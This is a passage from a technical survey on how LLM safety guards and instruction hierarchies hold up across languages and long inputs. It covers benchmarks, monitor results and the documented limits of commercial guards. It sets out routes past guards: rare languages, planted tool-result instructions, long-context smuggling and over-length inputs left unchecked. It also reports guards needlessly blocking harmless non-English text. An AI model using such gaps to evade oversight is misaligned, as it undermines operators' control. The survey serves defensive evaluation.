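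PolyGuardPrompts is more balanced, and its results can be roughly compared with English ones because some of PolyGuard's material was translated from WildGuardMix, an English collection that Bai and colleagues also used. WildGuard's F1 was 0.887 on the English prompts and 0.769 on the multilingual ones. Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.767 to 0.723, Qwen3Guard in strict mode fell from 0.890 to 0.878, and SingGuard-8B fell by less than 0.01. On average, guards with broad multilingual training have therefore closed most of the gap on this kind of test, though an average can hide a bad result in one language.

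### Southeast Asian languages

Shan and Yang used Google Translate to translate about 30,000 English prompts into nine languages: Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They published in July 2025, so the results don't cover later guards. The table gives unsafe recall.

| Guard | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, nine languages | Jailbreak prompts, ten languages |
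|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.78% | 49.63% | 41.02% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74% | 29.4% | 21.91% |

Shan and Yang report that Llama Guard's detection rate drops by 18 points on multilingual jailbreaks. That figure compares plain harmful requests in English (first column) with requests disguised as, for example, role-play or code in ten languages including English (third column). Both the language and the disguise change, and the requests come from different source collections. The first two columns give a fair comparison for language, and there Llama Guard lost 9 points and OpenAI's service lost 30.

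Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest guard in the study, did no better than a guard that flags prompts at random. It caught about 45% of unsafe prompts in English and in the other languages, but its precision over the whole test was only about 36%, which means it also flagged roughly 46% of safe prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B and OpenAI Moderation flagged only 1% to 2% of safe prompts, so their drop in detection outside English was real and not just the effect of a different threshold.

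### African languages and written policies

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from English questions by experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in that setting. One set of rules might cover health advice to young smokers in Nigeria. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate turned the rules and conversations into African languages, and the guard had to decide whether the assistant had broken a rule.

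The researchers kept only items whose rules and conversation both scored above 70% on an automatic measure of translation quality. They chose this cutoff after native speakers of four languages each reviewed 20 samples. The cutoff removed Tumbuka and cut Igbo from 388 items to 98, leaving 2,307 items in ten languages. The remaining items may be easier than average, because clear and simple text tends to translate well.

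The table gives F1 scores for some of the 15 models. The first six are guards and the last two are general models.

| Model | All in English | All in African languages | English rules, African-language conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.26 | 78.27 | 84.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.11 | 51.96 | 81.48 |
| CultureGuard-8B | 86.76 | 67.00 | 69.91 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.06 | 75.37 | 67.79 |
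| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.70 | 41.84 | 30.32 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.31 | 60.90 | 60.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.51 | 76.50 | 87.62 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.42 | 80.59 | 83.14 |

Even the best models lost 18 to 22 points when everything was in an African language. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the 20-billion-parameter version, so choosing a larger guard did not help. Eleven of the 15 models scored higher when the rules stayed in English, so operators should probably not translate a guard's policies without testing both versions.

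Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and CultureGuard judge text against their own fixed harm categories, so some of their errors come from a mismatch with the task, as their English scores already show. Abdullahi and colleagues report that CultureGuard missed the largest share of violations in English. If it missed a smaller share in African languages, its 20-point drop in F1 there must come from false alarms. Because half of the conversations were meant to be violations, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67, which is what CultureGuard scored with everything translated.

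When the rules were in English, selected models misjudged 19% of items in Swahili and 41% in Ewe. When everything was translated, the rates were 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 items, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. Error rates were broadly higher in languages with less text available, and a single multilingual average can hide these differences.

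### Agent guards when only the request changes language

All of these tests translate the text the guard has to judge. LinguaGuardBench, from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), changes only the language of the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger work at Kontext, a security company, and released the benchmark in October 2026.

It tests step-level guards, which decide before each tool call whether an agent's next action is safe. The guard reads the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool results, and the proposed action. The benchmark uses 1,220 labelled steps (868 safe and 352 unsafe) from an existing collection of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They come from only 58 different user requests. The researchers translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, leaving names, dates,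 amounts and addresses unchanged. The actions, tool results and labels stayed the same byte for byte, so translation can't have changed the correct answer.

A guard's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to language, and the study has three controls for this. The first is a placebo, which adds a space at the end of the English request and removes double spaces. The second is six English rewordings, including one with typing errors, one by a human and four in different styles by a language model. The third is repetition, with three runs for each guard that the researchers reached through a cloud provider's managed service. The main measure is the placebo-adjusted flip rate:

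adjusted flip rate = share of verdicts that change under translation − share that change under the placebo.

ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo, which changed only the spacing, so its adjusted rate was 10.5 points. The placebo was necessary because gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the spacing change alone.

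The study covers 19 guards, from 4-billion-parameter open models to commercial frontier models. One is a control version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that never receives the request, and gpt-oss-120b has no translation results because of usage limits. The table shows eight guards, with changes in percentage points for German, Turkish and Amharic, in that order.

| Guard | English recall | English false-positive rate | Change in false-positive rate | Change in recall |
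|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 7.2% | −0.1 / +0.5 / not run | −0.2 / −0.4 / not run |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | +4.7 / +4.1 / +5.0 | 0.0 / +0.3 / +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100.0% | 30.3% | +0.3 / +2.0 / +2.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | −0.7 / −0.6 / −1.4 | −3.1 / −4.3 / −7.4 |
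| Safiron 8B | 41.2% | 18.3% | +0.5 / +0.2 / −0.6 | −0.6 / −3.4 / −3.1 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | 7.1% | +3.6 / +2.8 / +1.8 | −2.6 / −3.1 / +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 91.8% | 43.8% | −7.6 / −3.8 / −3.8 | −0.9 / −1.4 / +1.7 |

Translation barely changed the results of frontier models. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, and only guards with fewer than 10 billion lost a statistically significant amount of recall. Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps when the request was in Amharic. But size is only a rough guide. TS-Guard is small and mostly blocked more, while ShieldAgent improved with translation, blocking fewer harmless steps in every translated language and keeping its recall.

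The four guards built for agents were the most sensitive group. Their average adjusted flip rate rose from 2.5 points in French to more than 6 in Swahili and Amharic. Across all nine interpretable guards below 13 billion parameters, including those four, the average was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Amharic is the only language in the set without a Latin script, so the study can't separate the effects of its script and its scarcity.

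Changes in error rates can hide much of this instability, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out. TS-Guard changed 8.6% of its verdicts in Amharic, about 105 of 1,220, but on net it blocked only about 16 more safe steps and caught one more unsafe step. The placebo alone changed about 55 verdicts, so translation added about 50.

Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it. No general-purpose model exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points on average across the six rewordings, and the guards that were affected at all were affected more by translation. The effect therefore comes mostly from the language rather than the phrasing.

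The changes were also concentrated in a few requests. When a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris was put into Turkish, the share of its 26 steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Long requests with numbered lists of tasks caused similar jumps in several guards. A company could therefore see a small average change even if its assistant refuses one common type of request from Turkish customers.

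Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest two mechanisms for the changed verdicts. In about 60% of steps, the agent's English reasoning repeats most of the user's request. Some guards, including Nemotron Nano 9B, changed more verdicts on those steps, possibly because of the mismatch between the non-English request and its English restatement. Others, including Nemotron 3.5, changed more where nothing repeated the request, which fits a general bias against non-English text. The researchers had predicted only the second pattern and found the split between guards afterwards, so the split needs a separate test.

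In all 3,660 comparisons, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on the original English step as on a control version without the user's request. It was deciding from the agent's history and the proposed action alone, so the language of the request could not affect its verdicts. That works on this benchmark, but it could fail where the request determines whether an action is safe. For example, sending a contract to an outside address is fine if the user asked for it, but it is a data leak if the instruction was planted.

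Of the study's 77 combinations of guard and language, 39 showed a statistically significant change in at least one error rate. Chance alone would produce about eight if the confidence intervals were accurate, but they are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 589 agent runs as separate units although only 58 requests were translated. Most of the open general-purpose models also wrongly blocked 26% to 37% of safe steps in English, so many would be hard to use in any language. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, and the researchers relied on two model judges and back-translation for requests in those languages.

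The benchmark measures whether a guard's verdict stays the same when the user's language changes. It doesn't measure whether an injected instruction in another language gets past the guard, because the attacks were left unchanged. It also doesn't run any tools or test whether the main model would obey the injected instruction. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the user's request as an attack surface for someone who controls its language. In indirect injection, though, the attacker controls a document or web page and can at most choose victims who write in a language the guard handles badly.

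### Training guards for more languages

The direct remedy is to train guards on the languages that users write in. Shan and Yang fine-tuned SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, by adding a small set of trained parameters. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 15.07% of harmful prompts in their test. Afterwards it caught 97.23%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, calculated from its precision. A fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter version did almost as well, catching 96.5%. Training on the languages alone was therefore far from enough without examples of what to flag.

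The test was easy for this guard because its training and test prompts came from the same collections. The plain harmful prompts came from one collection and all of the safe prompts from another, so a guard could do well partly by learning to tell the two collections apart. It could score much lower on prompts from other sources.

Collecting examples in every language is expensive, so Bansal and Mishra tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. Their guard uses XLM-R, an encoder that had already learned from text in all 100. They translated one set of harmful prompts into each language and computed the language's average vector,

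c_L = (1/N) Σ e(x_i, L),

where e(x_i, L) is the encoder's vector for prompt i in language L. They then sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages and took one or two well-resourced languages from each for training. The idea is that what the guard learns from Hindi, for instance, will carry over to Marathi and Sinhala, because the encoder represents them in similar ways.

On translated benchmarks, the larger version averaged an F1 of 86.34 in English. In 11 languages outside its safety training, its average ranged from 82.64 (Icelandic) to 86.32 (Javanese), so transfer worked well in this test. A model trained on Hindi scored 83.91 in Assamese, compared with 84.65 for a model trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, it scored 86.11, compared with 85.59 for a model trained on Sindhi.

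The grouping may matter less than the method implies. A model trained on Chinese scored 82.68 on the Indian language group, and one trained on Hindi scored 86.26. The Chinese-trained model led by less than a point on the East and Southeast Asian group, 85.83 to 85.07. Training on both languages beat training on either alone in both groups, so much of the benefit may come from training on varied languages.

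The claim "Supports 100 languages" is also broader than the evidence supports. The detailed results cover 11 languages that weren't used in training, all tested with machine-translated text, and report only F1. HarmBench, one of the six benchmarks, contains only harmful requests, so its F1 doesn't reflect false alarms. F1 there equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, so the larger model's score of 85.99 in Pashto means a recall of about 75%. Its recall in English was 77%, so the gap between the two languages is small, but the guard misses about a quarter of the harmful requests in both.

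Carelessly adding other languages to a guard's training data can teach it to flag harmless text in those languages. Developers often translate harmful prompts to imitate attackers but leave the safe examples in English. If 900 of 1,000 Thai training examples are harmful, a guard that flags everything in Thai script is right on 90% of them, but it then blocks every ordinary user who writes in Thai. The payment scanner in the previous section had this kind of fault, and many of its false alarms came from harmless Hebrew policy text.

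*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes training data designed to prevent this. The data includes both safe and unsafe examples across 46 languages, so that neither language nor script predicts the label. It also pairs each type of harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, so that the useful difference between them is intent. The 0.8-billion-parameter version averaged a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% on seven benchmarks. These averages show that the small guard is capable, but not how much balancing the languages contributed. A direct test would train one guard on balanced data and another on unbalanced data, then compare their false-positive rates on harmless text in each script.

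Setting a separate threshold for each language is an easier option when a guard's scores have shifted but it still ranks harmful text above harmless text. This requires labelled examples in every language, and it won't help a guard like Llama Guard 3 1B if its scores no longer separate the two groups at all. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest separate thresholds as a possible fix for guards that block too much, but did not test them.

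### Translating the text first

An operator can also translate each input into English, the language in which the guard works best. There is little evidence for this defence. Demirkiran and Ernstberger list it as untested for agent guards. DecipherGuard, the decoding system from the previous section, translates Zulu into English before classification, but its published gain of 18.58 points also includes results for Base64 and shifted alphabets.

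The African-language results give a rough idea of how much translating conversations into English could help a guard. Those conversations were originally in English, so a perfect translator would return the English version. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26 on the English version and 78.27 on the fully translated one, so translation could recover up to 19 points. PolyGuard scored slightly lower on the English version than on the translated one, so translation would probably not help it.

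Real translation would recover less, and the losses would be largest in the languages where guards perform worst. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated 58 requests into Amharic, they had to repair four of the translations. One had changed "both lunch and dinner" to "lunch or dinner", and others had changed "highest-rated" to "highly rated". Even small errors like these matter for a guard for agents, which has to judge whether an action matches the request. Translation can also soften a harmful request until it looks acceptable. For this reason, Bai and colleagues rechecked every translated training example and discarded those whose intent had changed, but a guard in live use has no trusted original to check against.

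The translator adds delay and cost to every request it handles. If it is a language model, a planted instruction might also influence the translation. As with decoded text, the guard should therefore score both the original and the translation, so it can still flag a harmful original when the translation is poor.

### Text that mixes languages

Many people switch languages within a sentence, and a guard that handles two languages separately may fail when they are mixed. Bansal and Mishra tested several guards on CSRT, a set of prompts that each mix words from different languages. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 76.86, DuoGuard 53.14, a 2.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard model 90.59, and the smaller CREST model 93.22. If every CSRT prompt is harmful, as is usual in a red-teaming set, those scores correspond to recall of about 62%, 36%, 83% and 87%.

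DuoGuard's developers trained it for many languages, and CREST reports single-language scores above 60 for it in all five European languages tested. DuoGuard scored lower on text that mixes languages than on any of those five, though the prompts also differed. The CREST models' strong result is probably due partly to their encoder, which represents many languages in a shared space, so a sentence doesn't have to be in a single language.

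None of these scores measures how often the guards flag harmless text that mixes languages. A guard that flags text because it mixes languages would score high on CSRT but block ordinary conversation in places where people normally switch between languages.

Mixed-language text also complicates translation. A language detector that assigns one language to a whole document will usually pick the document's most common one, so a single planted sentence in another language could pass through untranslated. Detecting the language of each passage reduces that risk but gives the detector less text, which makes short passages, names and words in an unusual script easy to misidentify. Agents encounter mixed-language text even when nobody is trying to evade a guard, such as when a user asks in German about an English contract and the agent reasons about it in English.

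## Do long inputs and other languages change which instructions a model obeys?

An instruction that gets past a guard does harm only if the main model follows it, which depends partly on input length and language. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) reports that one model's compliance with a rule to answer in English fell from 61.7% to zero as a conversation grew by seven harmless exchanges. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) reports that many models follow an operator's rule more reliably when it is in English, though language made little difference for the strongest model tested.

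### Which instruction should win

The instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, who work at OpenAI, use the order

system > developer > user > tool.

The company that provides the model writes the system message, and whoever builds the application writes the developer message. Tool messages carry search results, files and other outside data. Many studies omit the developer message and put the operator's rules in the system message.

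Guo and colleagues also give a rule for resolving conflicts. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let C_i be the replies that satisfy the instructions from source i. Working down from the top of the order,

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any reply satisfies both, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

Suppose the contract assistant's system message forbids commas because another program reads the replies as comma-separated data. The user asks for a summary of a contract, and the file contains a line saying that replies must have at least three commas. The system message limits the acceptable replies to those without commas, and the user's request limits them further to summaries of the contract. None of these replies has three commas, so the model should ignore the line in the file.

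Taken literally, this rule would let the model follow the line in the file if it said to email the contract to an outside address and no higher-priority message forbade that. Kariyappa and Suh close this gap by also counting an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the higher-priority sources have authorised.

They also point out that the same text can be an instruction in one context and data in another. In their example, a system message forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider's email asks when the next product will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the question is something to report. If the user tells the assistant to answer the emails, the question becomes a request for details the system message forbids sharing. A guard that scores the email alone can't tell these cases apart.

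### How testers score a conflict

Most tests use pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, so that a short program can check which one the model followed. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, sort the replies into those that satisfy only the higher-priority instruction (a share R₁), only the lower-priority one (R₂), or neither. Their priority adherence ratio is

R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

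If the contract assistant writes 60 replies with no commas, 10 with one or two, and 30 with three or more, the ratio is 60/(60 + 30), or 67%.

Moon and colleagues instead compare the model with itself:

compliance rate = score with the conflict / score without it.

If the assistant avoids commas in 80 of 100 replies when the file contains no contrary line, and in 60 of 100 when it does, its compliance rate is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by the 80 corrects for rules that the model finds hard to follow even without a contrary line. But the rate doesn't show how often the assistant obeyed the file, because a reply with one stray comma counts the same as a reply with three.

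Older models did badly on tests with conflicting instructions. GPT-4o followed a single format rule 90.8% of the time in Geng and colleagues' simple prompts. This fell to 47.0% when the rule was in the system message and the user contradicted it.

### Training models to respect the hierarchy

Guo and colleagues train models by reinforcement learning, which makes good replies more likely by rewarding them. Each task has a high-priority rule, a slot for a conflicting message and a program that checks the reply. During training, a second model writes the conflicting messages and revises them based on the results. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that failures come from following the wrong instruction rather than from a lack of skill.

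A model could earn rewards on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model did somewhat worse in ordinary chats, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

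Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that existing training sets leave out conflicts between two goals. A goal is a task, and a constraint limits how to do it. The sets they examined contain only conflicts between a goal and a constraint or between two constraints. To fill the gap, they wrote pairs of messages, each with an instruction to process the text of the other. For example, the system message says to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply puts the user's instruction inside tags without carrying it out.

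Training on 9,544 of these pairs raised the average compliance rate on four benchmarks with other kinds of conflict by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. The training instructions were all in English, but one of the four benchmarks was Moon and colleagues' multilingual test. The published score for that test averages every pairing of languages, so the gain may differ between pairings. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to the trained models.

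Their results before training also show that a model can fail to comply without obeying the wrong source. Qwen3.6-27B gave exactly the right reply only 9.7% of the time, but in 97.5% of its failures it chose the right task and made a mistake carrying it out. Gemma 4 12B scored higher, at 42.3%, but an attacker would have had more success with it. The published counts imply that it carried out the user's competing task exactly in about 23% of cases.

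### Conflicts within and across languages

XIH-Bench covers English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Moon and colleagues tested 13 models from five families on its 78,894 items. Each conflict between a higher-priority and a lower-priority instruction appears in all 36 language combinations, while the task stays the same.

There are four kinds of conflict. The first concerns the format of the reply, like the comma rule. In the second, the higher-priority instruction is to translate a passage, while the lower-priority one is to answer a question about it. The third tests whether a model protects an access code, and the fourth tests whether it keeps an assigned persona.

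The table gives average compliance rates. The split by language in the first two rows comes from averaging the published results for each pairing.

| Conflict | All pairings | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 45.2% | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| System message against tool output | 56.1% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| User against tool output | 60.9% | 55.7% | 62.0% |

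Models complied more often when the two instructions were in different languages. Moon and colleagues call this the Language Boundary Effect and report an average gain of 3.0 points, with a gain in 12 of the 13 models. Most of it comes from conflicts between the user and tool output, where the gain is 6.2 points, compared with 1.3 and 1.6 points for the other two types of conflict.

In indirect prompt injection, these models were on average slightly better at resisting a planted instruction in a foreign language than one in the user's own language. A change of language that helps an attack get past the guard may therefore make it slightly less effective against the model. The researchers suggest that the change helps models keep the two sources of instructions apart, but they didn't test this explanation. The effect also disappeared in persona conflicts once they adjusted for the model, the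 languages and the type of conflict.

The direction of the language difference matters more. The average compliance rate was about 61% with an English rule above a Hindi instruction, and about 51% when the languages were swapped. The next table shows six of the models. Each figure averages over all the languages on the other side of the conflict, so a high figure in the last two columns means the model easily overrides instructions in that language.

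| Model | Rule in English | Rule in Hindi | Contrary instruction in English | Contrary instruction in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.5% | 54.5% | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 36.5% | 30.5% | 31.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 27.5% |

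The likely reason is that models follow instructions better in some languages than in others. *XIFBench* (2025), which tested single instructions in six languages, found that models struggle more in low-resource languages. When an operator's rule conflicts with an attacker's instruction, the model is less likely to follow the one in the weaker language, so this weakness can help either the attacker or the operator. Tests that give the model one instruction at a time can't show this effect.

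The language in which rules work best also depends on the model. Qwen3-30B complied most with rules in Chinese (25.2%, against about 20% in the other languages), while Mistral-Small complied more with rules in German, French and Spanish. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an English rule did 11 points better than a rule in any other language. Contrary instructions were hardest to override in Chinese for Llama-3.1-70B and in Hindi for GPT-5-nano, the latter being the reverse of the usual pattern. An operator with customers in several languages therefore has good reason to test the system prompt in more than one language on the model it uses.

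The source of the contrary instruction can matter far more than its language. When tool output contradicted the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rate was between 84% and 94% in every language pairing. When the user contradicted the system message, the rate was between 19% and 50%. A larger model wasn't always better, since Qwen3-4B had a higher average than Qwen3-30B.

These results are a poor guide to rare languages, because all six languages tested are widely used and the researchers chose most of them for their official support in the models. Most of the tests are also single exchanges. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 scored so close to the maximum that its results could vary little between languages. Newer frontier models may vary just as little, but operators of small open models can't assume that theirs will.

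### When the rule is far back in the conversation

Kariyappa and Suh tested what happens as the distance between two conflicting instructions grows. They used the conflicts over format and safety rules from *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of nine tasks that programs can score. They put the rule in the system message, added zero, four or eight harmless exchanges, and ended with a user message that contradicted the rule.

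They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. A judge model read these steps for every failed reply and assigned the failure to the earliest point where the process broke down. In the comma example, the three possible points would be:

| Failure point | What happens |
|---|---|
| Identifying the instructions | The reasoning never mentions the rule against commas |
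| Resolving the conflict | The reasoning mentions both instructions but gives priority to the line in the file |
| Carrying out the resolution | The reasoning settles on a reply without commas, and the reply contains commas |

Failures generally became more common as conversations grew longer, especially with format rules. Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed to resolve these conflicts when nothing separated the two instructions, but in longer conversations it increasingly failed to identify the rule. Gemma 4 31B shifted in the same direction but had fewer failures overall.

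The pattern was different for safety rules. Gemma followed them reliably at every length. Qwen failed more often, mainly because it prioritized the wrong instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often in longer conversations, and most of its failures came at the last step. In one safety test, a model noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret code, then included the code in its reply.

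A model can still find a rule that it no longer follows. With eight exchanges added to the conversation, Gemma broke its English-only rule and answered in French every time the user asked. But when the researchers asked it whether the user's request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right.

The diagnoses are less certain than the failure counts, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced its reply, and the judge can misread that reasoning.

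Eight exchanges are also far shorter than the inputs in the guard tests, which ran to 32,768 words and, for Gemini, to about a million tokens. The contrary instruction was always the last message, where it is easiest to notice, while the operator's rule got further back with each exchange. In long-context instruction smuggling, the attacker's instruction is buried in the text instead. The study therefore shows that a model can become less likely to follow a rule as the rule gets further back, but not whether it would follow an instruction in the middle of a 200-page file.

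### Asking the model to check for conflicts

Because the models could spot conflicts when asked directly, Kariyappa and Suh tried two fixes that need no training. An input monitor runs a second copy of the model on the same conversation, in parallel with the main reply, and asks it only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If so, the system discards the reply, adds a warning and restarts the model's reply. An output monitor checks the draft reply against the higher-priority instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

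The table shows the share of conflicts that each monitor detected, then the share of compatible requests that caused a needless warning.

| Model | Rules | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Format | 99.6% / 0.2% | 97.6% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | Format | 99.4% / 2.4% | 96.7% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Format | 98.2% / 12.2% | 88.7% / 13.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Safety | 96.1% / 0.1% | 94.0% / 0.0% |
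| GPT-5.3 | Safety | 93.0% / 0.1% | 90.9% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety | 79.3% / 0.4% | 73.5% / 20.8% |

The output monitor reduced failures on format rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. It raised Gemma's median response time from 46.8 to 69.4 seconds, while the input monitor raised it to 54.8.

Both monitors were less effective when an attacking model could revise its message after each attempt. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, while the output monitor reduced them by 49% and 30%. The reductions on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were smaller.

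The input monitor had flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but it only added a warning, and the model broke the rule anyway. Blocking every flagged message would have stopped most of these attacks, but it would also have blocked the requests the monitor had flagged needlessly. The output monitor, by contrast, had accepted most of the replies that broke a rule.

### A guard miss and an obeyed instruction

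The harm from a guard's misses also depends on how often the model behind it obeys the planted instructions. Kariyappa and Suh also ran models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the tool results of simulated agents. Without any monitor, the attacks succeeded 3.69% of the time against Gemma 4 31B, 0.53% against GPT-5.3 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a guard that missed all of them would have let through few that worked. In the paper-review test by Liu and colleagues, undefended attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, so nearly every attack a guard missed there would have worked.

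The rate that matters to an operator is

P(attack succeeds) = P(guard misses it) × P(model obeys it, given that the guard missed it).

The last term can differ from the model's average rate of obedience, because the attacks that a guard misses may be unusually persuasive or weak. The following invented results for 1,000 attacks show the difference. To fill in the top row, a tester would also run the main model, with simulated tools, on the attacks the guard blocked.

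| | Model obeys | Model ignores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 10 | 690 | 700 |
| Guard misses | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The guard misses 30% of the attacks, and the model obeys 4% of all of them. A tester who measured these rates separately and multiplied them would expect 12 successful attacks, less than half the actual 30. The estimate is too low because the attacks that get past this guard are also more likely to work on the model.

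The error could also be in the opposite direction. As with encoded text, an instruction the guard misses does no harm if the model can't read it either. An instruction in ordinary, businesslike prose is more worrying, because the guard can classify it as harmless while the model can easily follow it.

None of the studies discussed so far measures both steps with a rare language in a very long input. Moon and colleagues tested short inputs and widely used languages, and Kariyappa and Suh didn't vary the language of the messages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger included Swahili and Amharic, but only to test whether the guards' verdicts changed. We therefore don't know how often a model would obey an Amharic sentence deep in a long English contract.

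Distance weakened the operator's rule, while a difference in language slightly strengthened it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger when both are present, and we can't work that out by adding the separate results. Languages that take more tokens per page could make the problem worse by putting more tokens between the rule and the model's reply.

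## What can a regression suite show about a guard, and what does it leave untested?

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a developer reruns after each change to a guard. It shows whether the guard has started to miss attacks in the suite that it used to catch. A pass is much weaker evidence about attacks outside the suite, and most attacks are outside it. An Amharic instruction deep in a long English contract is only one of tens of thousands of combinations of language, length and position.

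### Limits that the makers document

An operator can find some gaps by reading the documentation, before running any tests. The table gives the published input limits of three guards.

| Guard | Longest input per request | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | The operator has to split them |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt, plus 10,000 for up to five documents together | The request fails |
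| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens, about 262,000 characters | The filter reports a match if it finds one, and otherwise reports that it skipped detection |

Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists the Azure limits. TrueFoundry, whose software connects applications to AI models and guards, confirms that longer prompts fail unless the operator splits them. Google Cloud applies no token limit to text that an application streams to Model Armor.

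These limits determine what a long-input test measures. At about six characters per English word, all eight lengths in the LongGuard benchmark fit into one Model Armor request. Prompt Shields can take the three shortest, and Prompt Guard 2 can take only the 256-word inputs. A 4,096-word test therefore measures Model Armor's own ability to handle long text. For the other two guards, it also measures how well the operator's software splits the text and combines the scores.

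Model Armor's "skipped" result needs a separate test, because an application that blocks only when the filter reports a match will allow an over-length text that the filter has not fully checked. The suite should send such a text through the whole application and confirm that the application treats it as unchecked.

Language coverage varies more than the length limits do:

| Guard | Languages the maker lists for attack detection |
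|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 8 evaluated |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 8 trained and tested |
| Google Model Armor | 9 tested |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 84 entries, of which 17 are tuned and tested and 67 only tested |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | 3 tuned and tested |

English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish are the only languages on every list except the Classic tier's. Microsoft still named the same eight languages in August 2026. The Bedrock figures come from AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in the documentation for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. Some of the 84 entries are variants, such as Russian in Latin letters. AWS warns on that page that the guardrails are ineffective in unlisted languages, and advises customers to test the ones they need.

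Support can also differ between parts of one product. Bedrock's filter for topics the operator has banned supports Amharic and Zulu, but its filter for prompt attacks doesn't, and its word filter supports only English, French and Spanish. Only Bedrock's Standard tier detects attempts to extract the system prompt. A test result from one tier or filter therefore doesn't carry over to another.

The languages a guard supports can also depend on where it runs. In regions with limited support, Google Cloud offers injection detection only in English. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Japan, Singapore and the UK had limited support in mid-2026. A Japanese company that kept all its processing in Japan could therefore have had a guard that didn't officially support Japanese. Since August 2026, customers in such regions have been able to get the missing features by letting Google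 process their data elsewhere.

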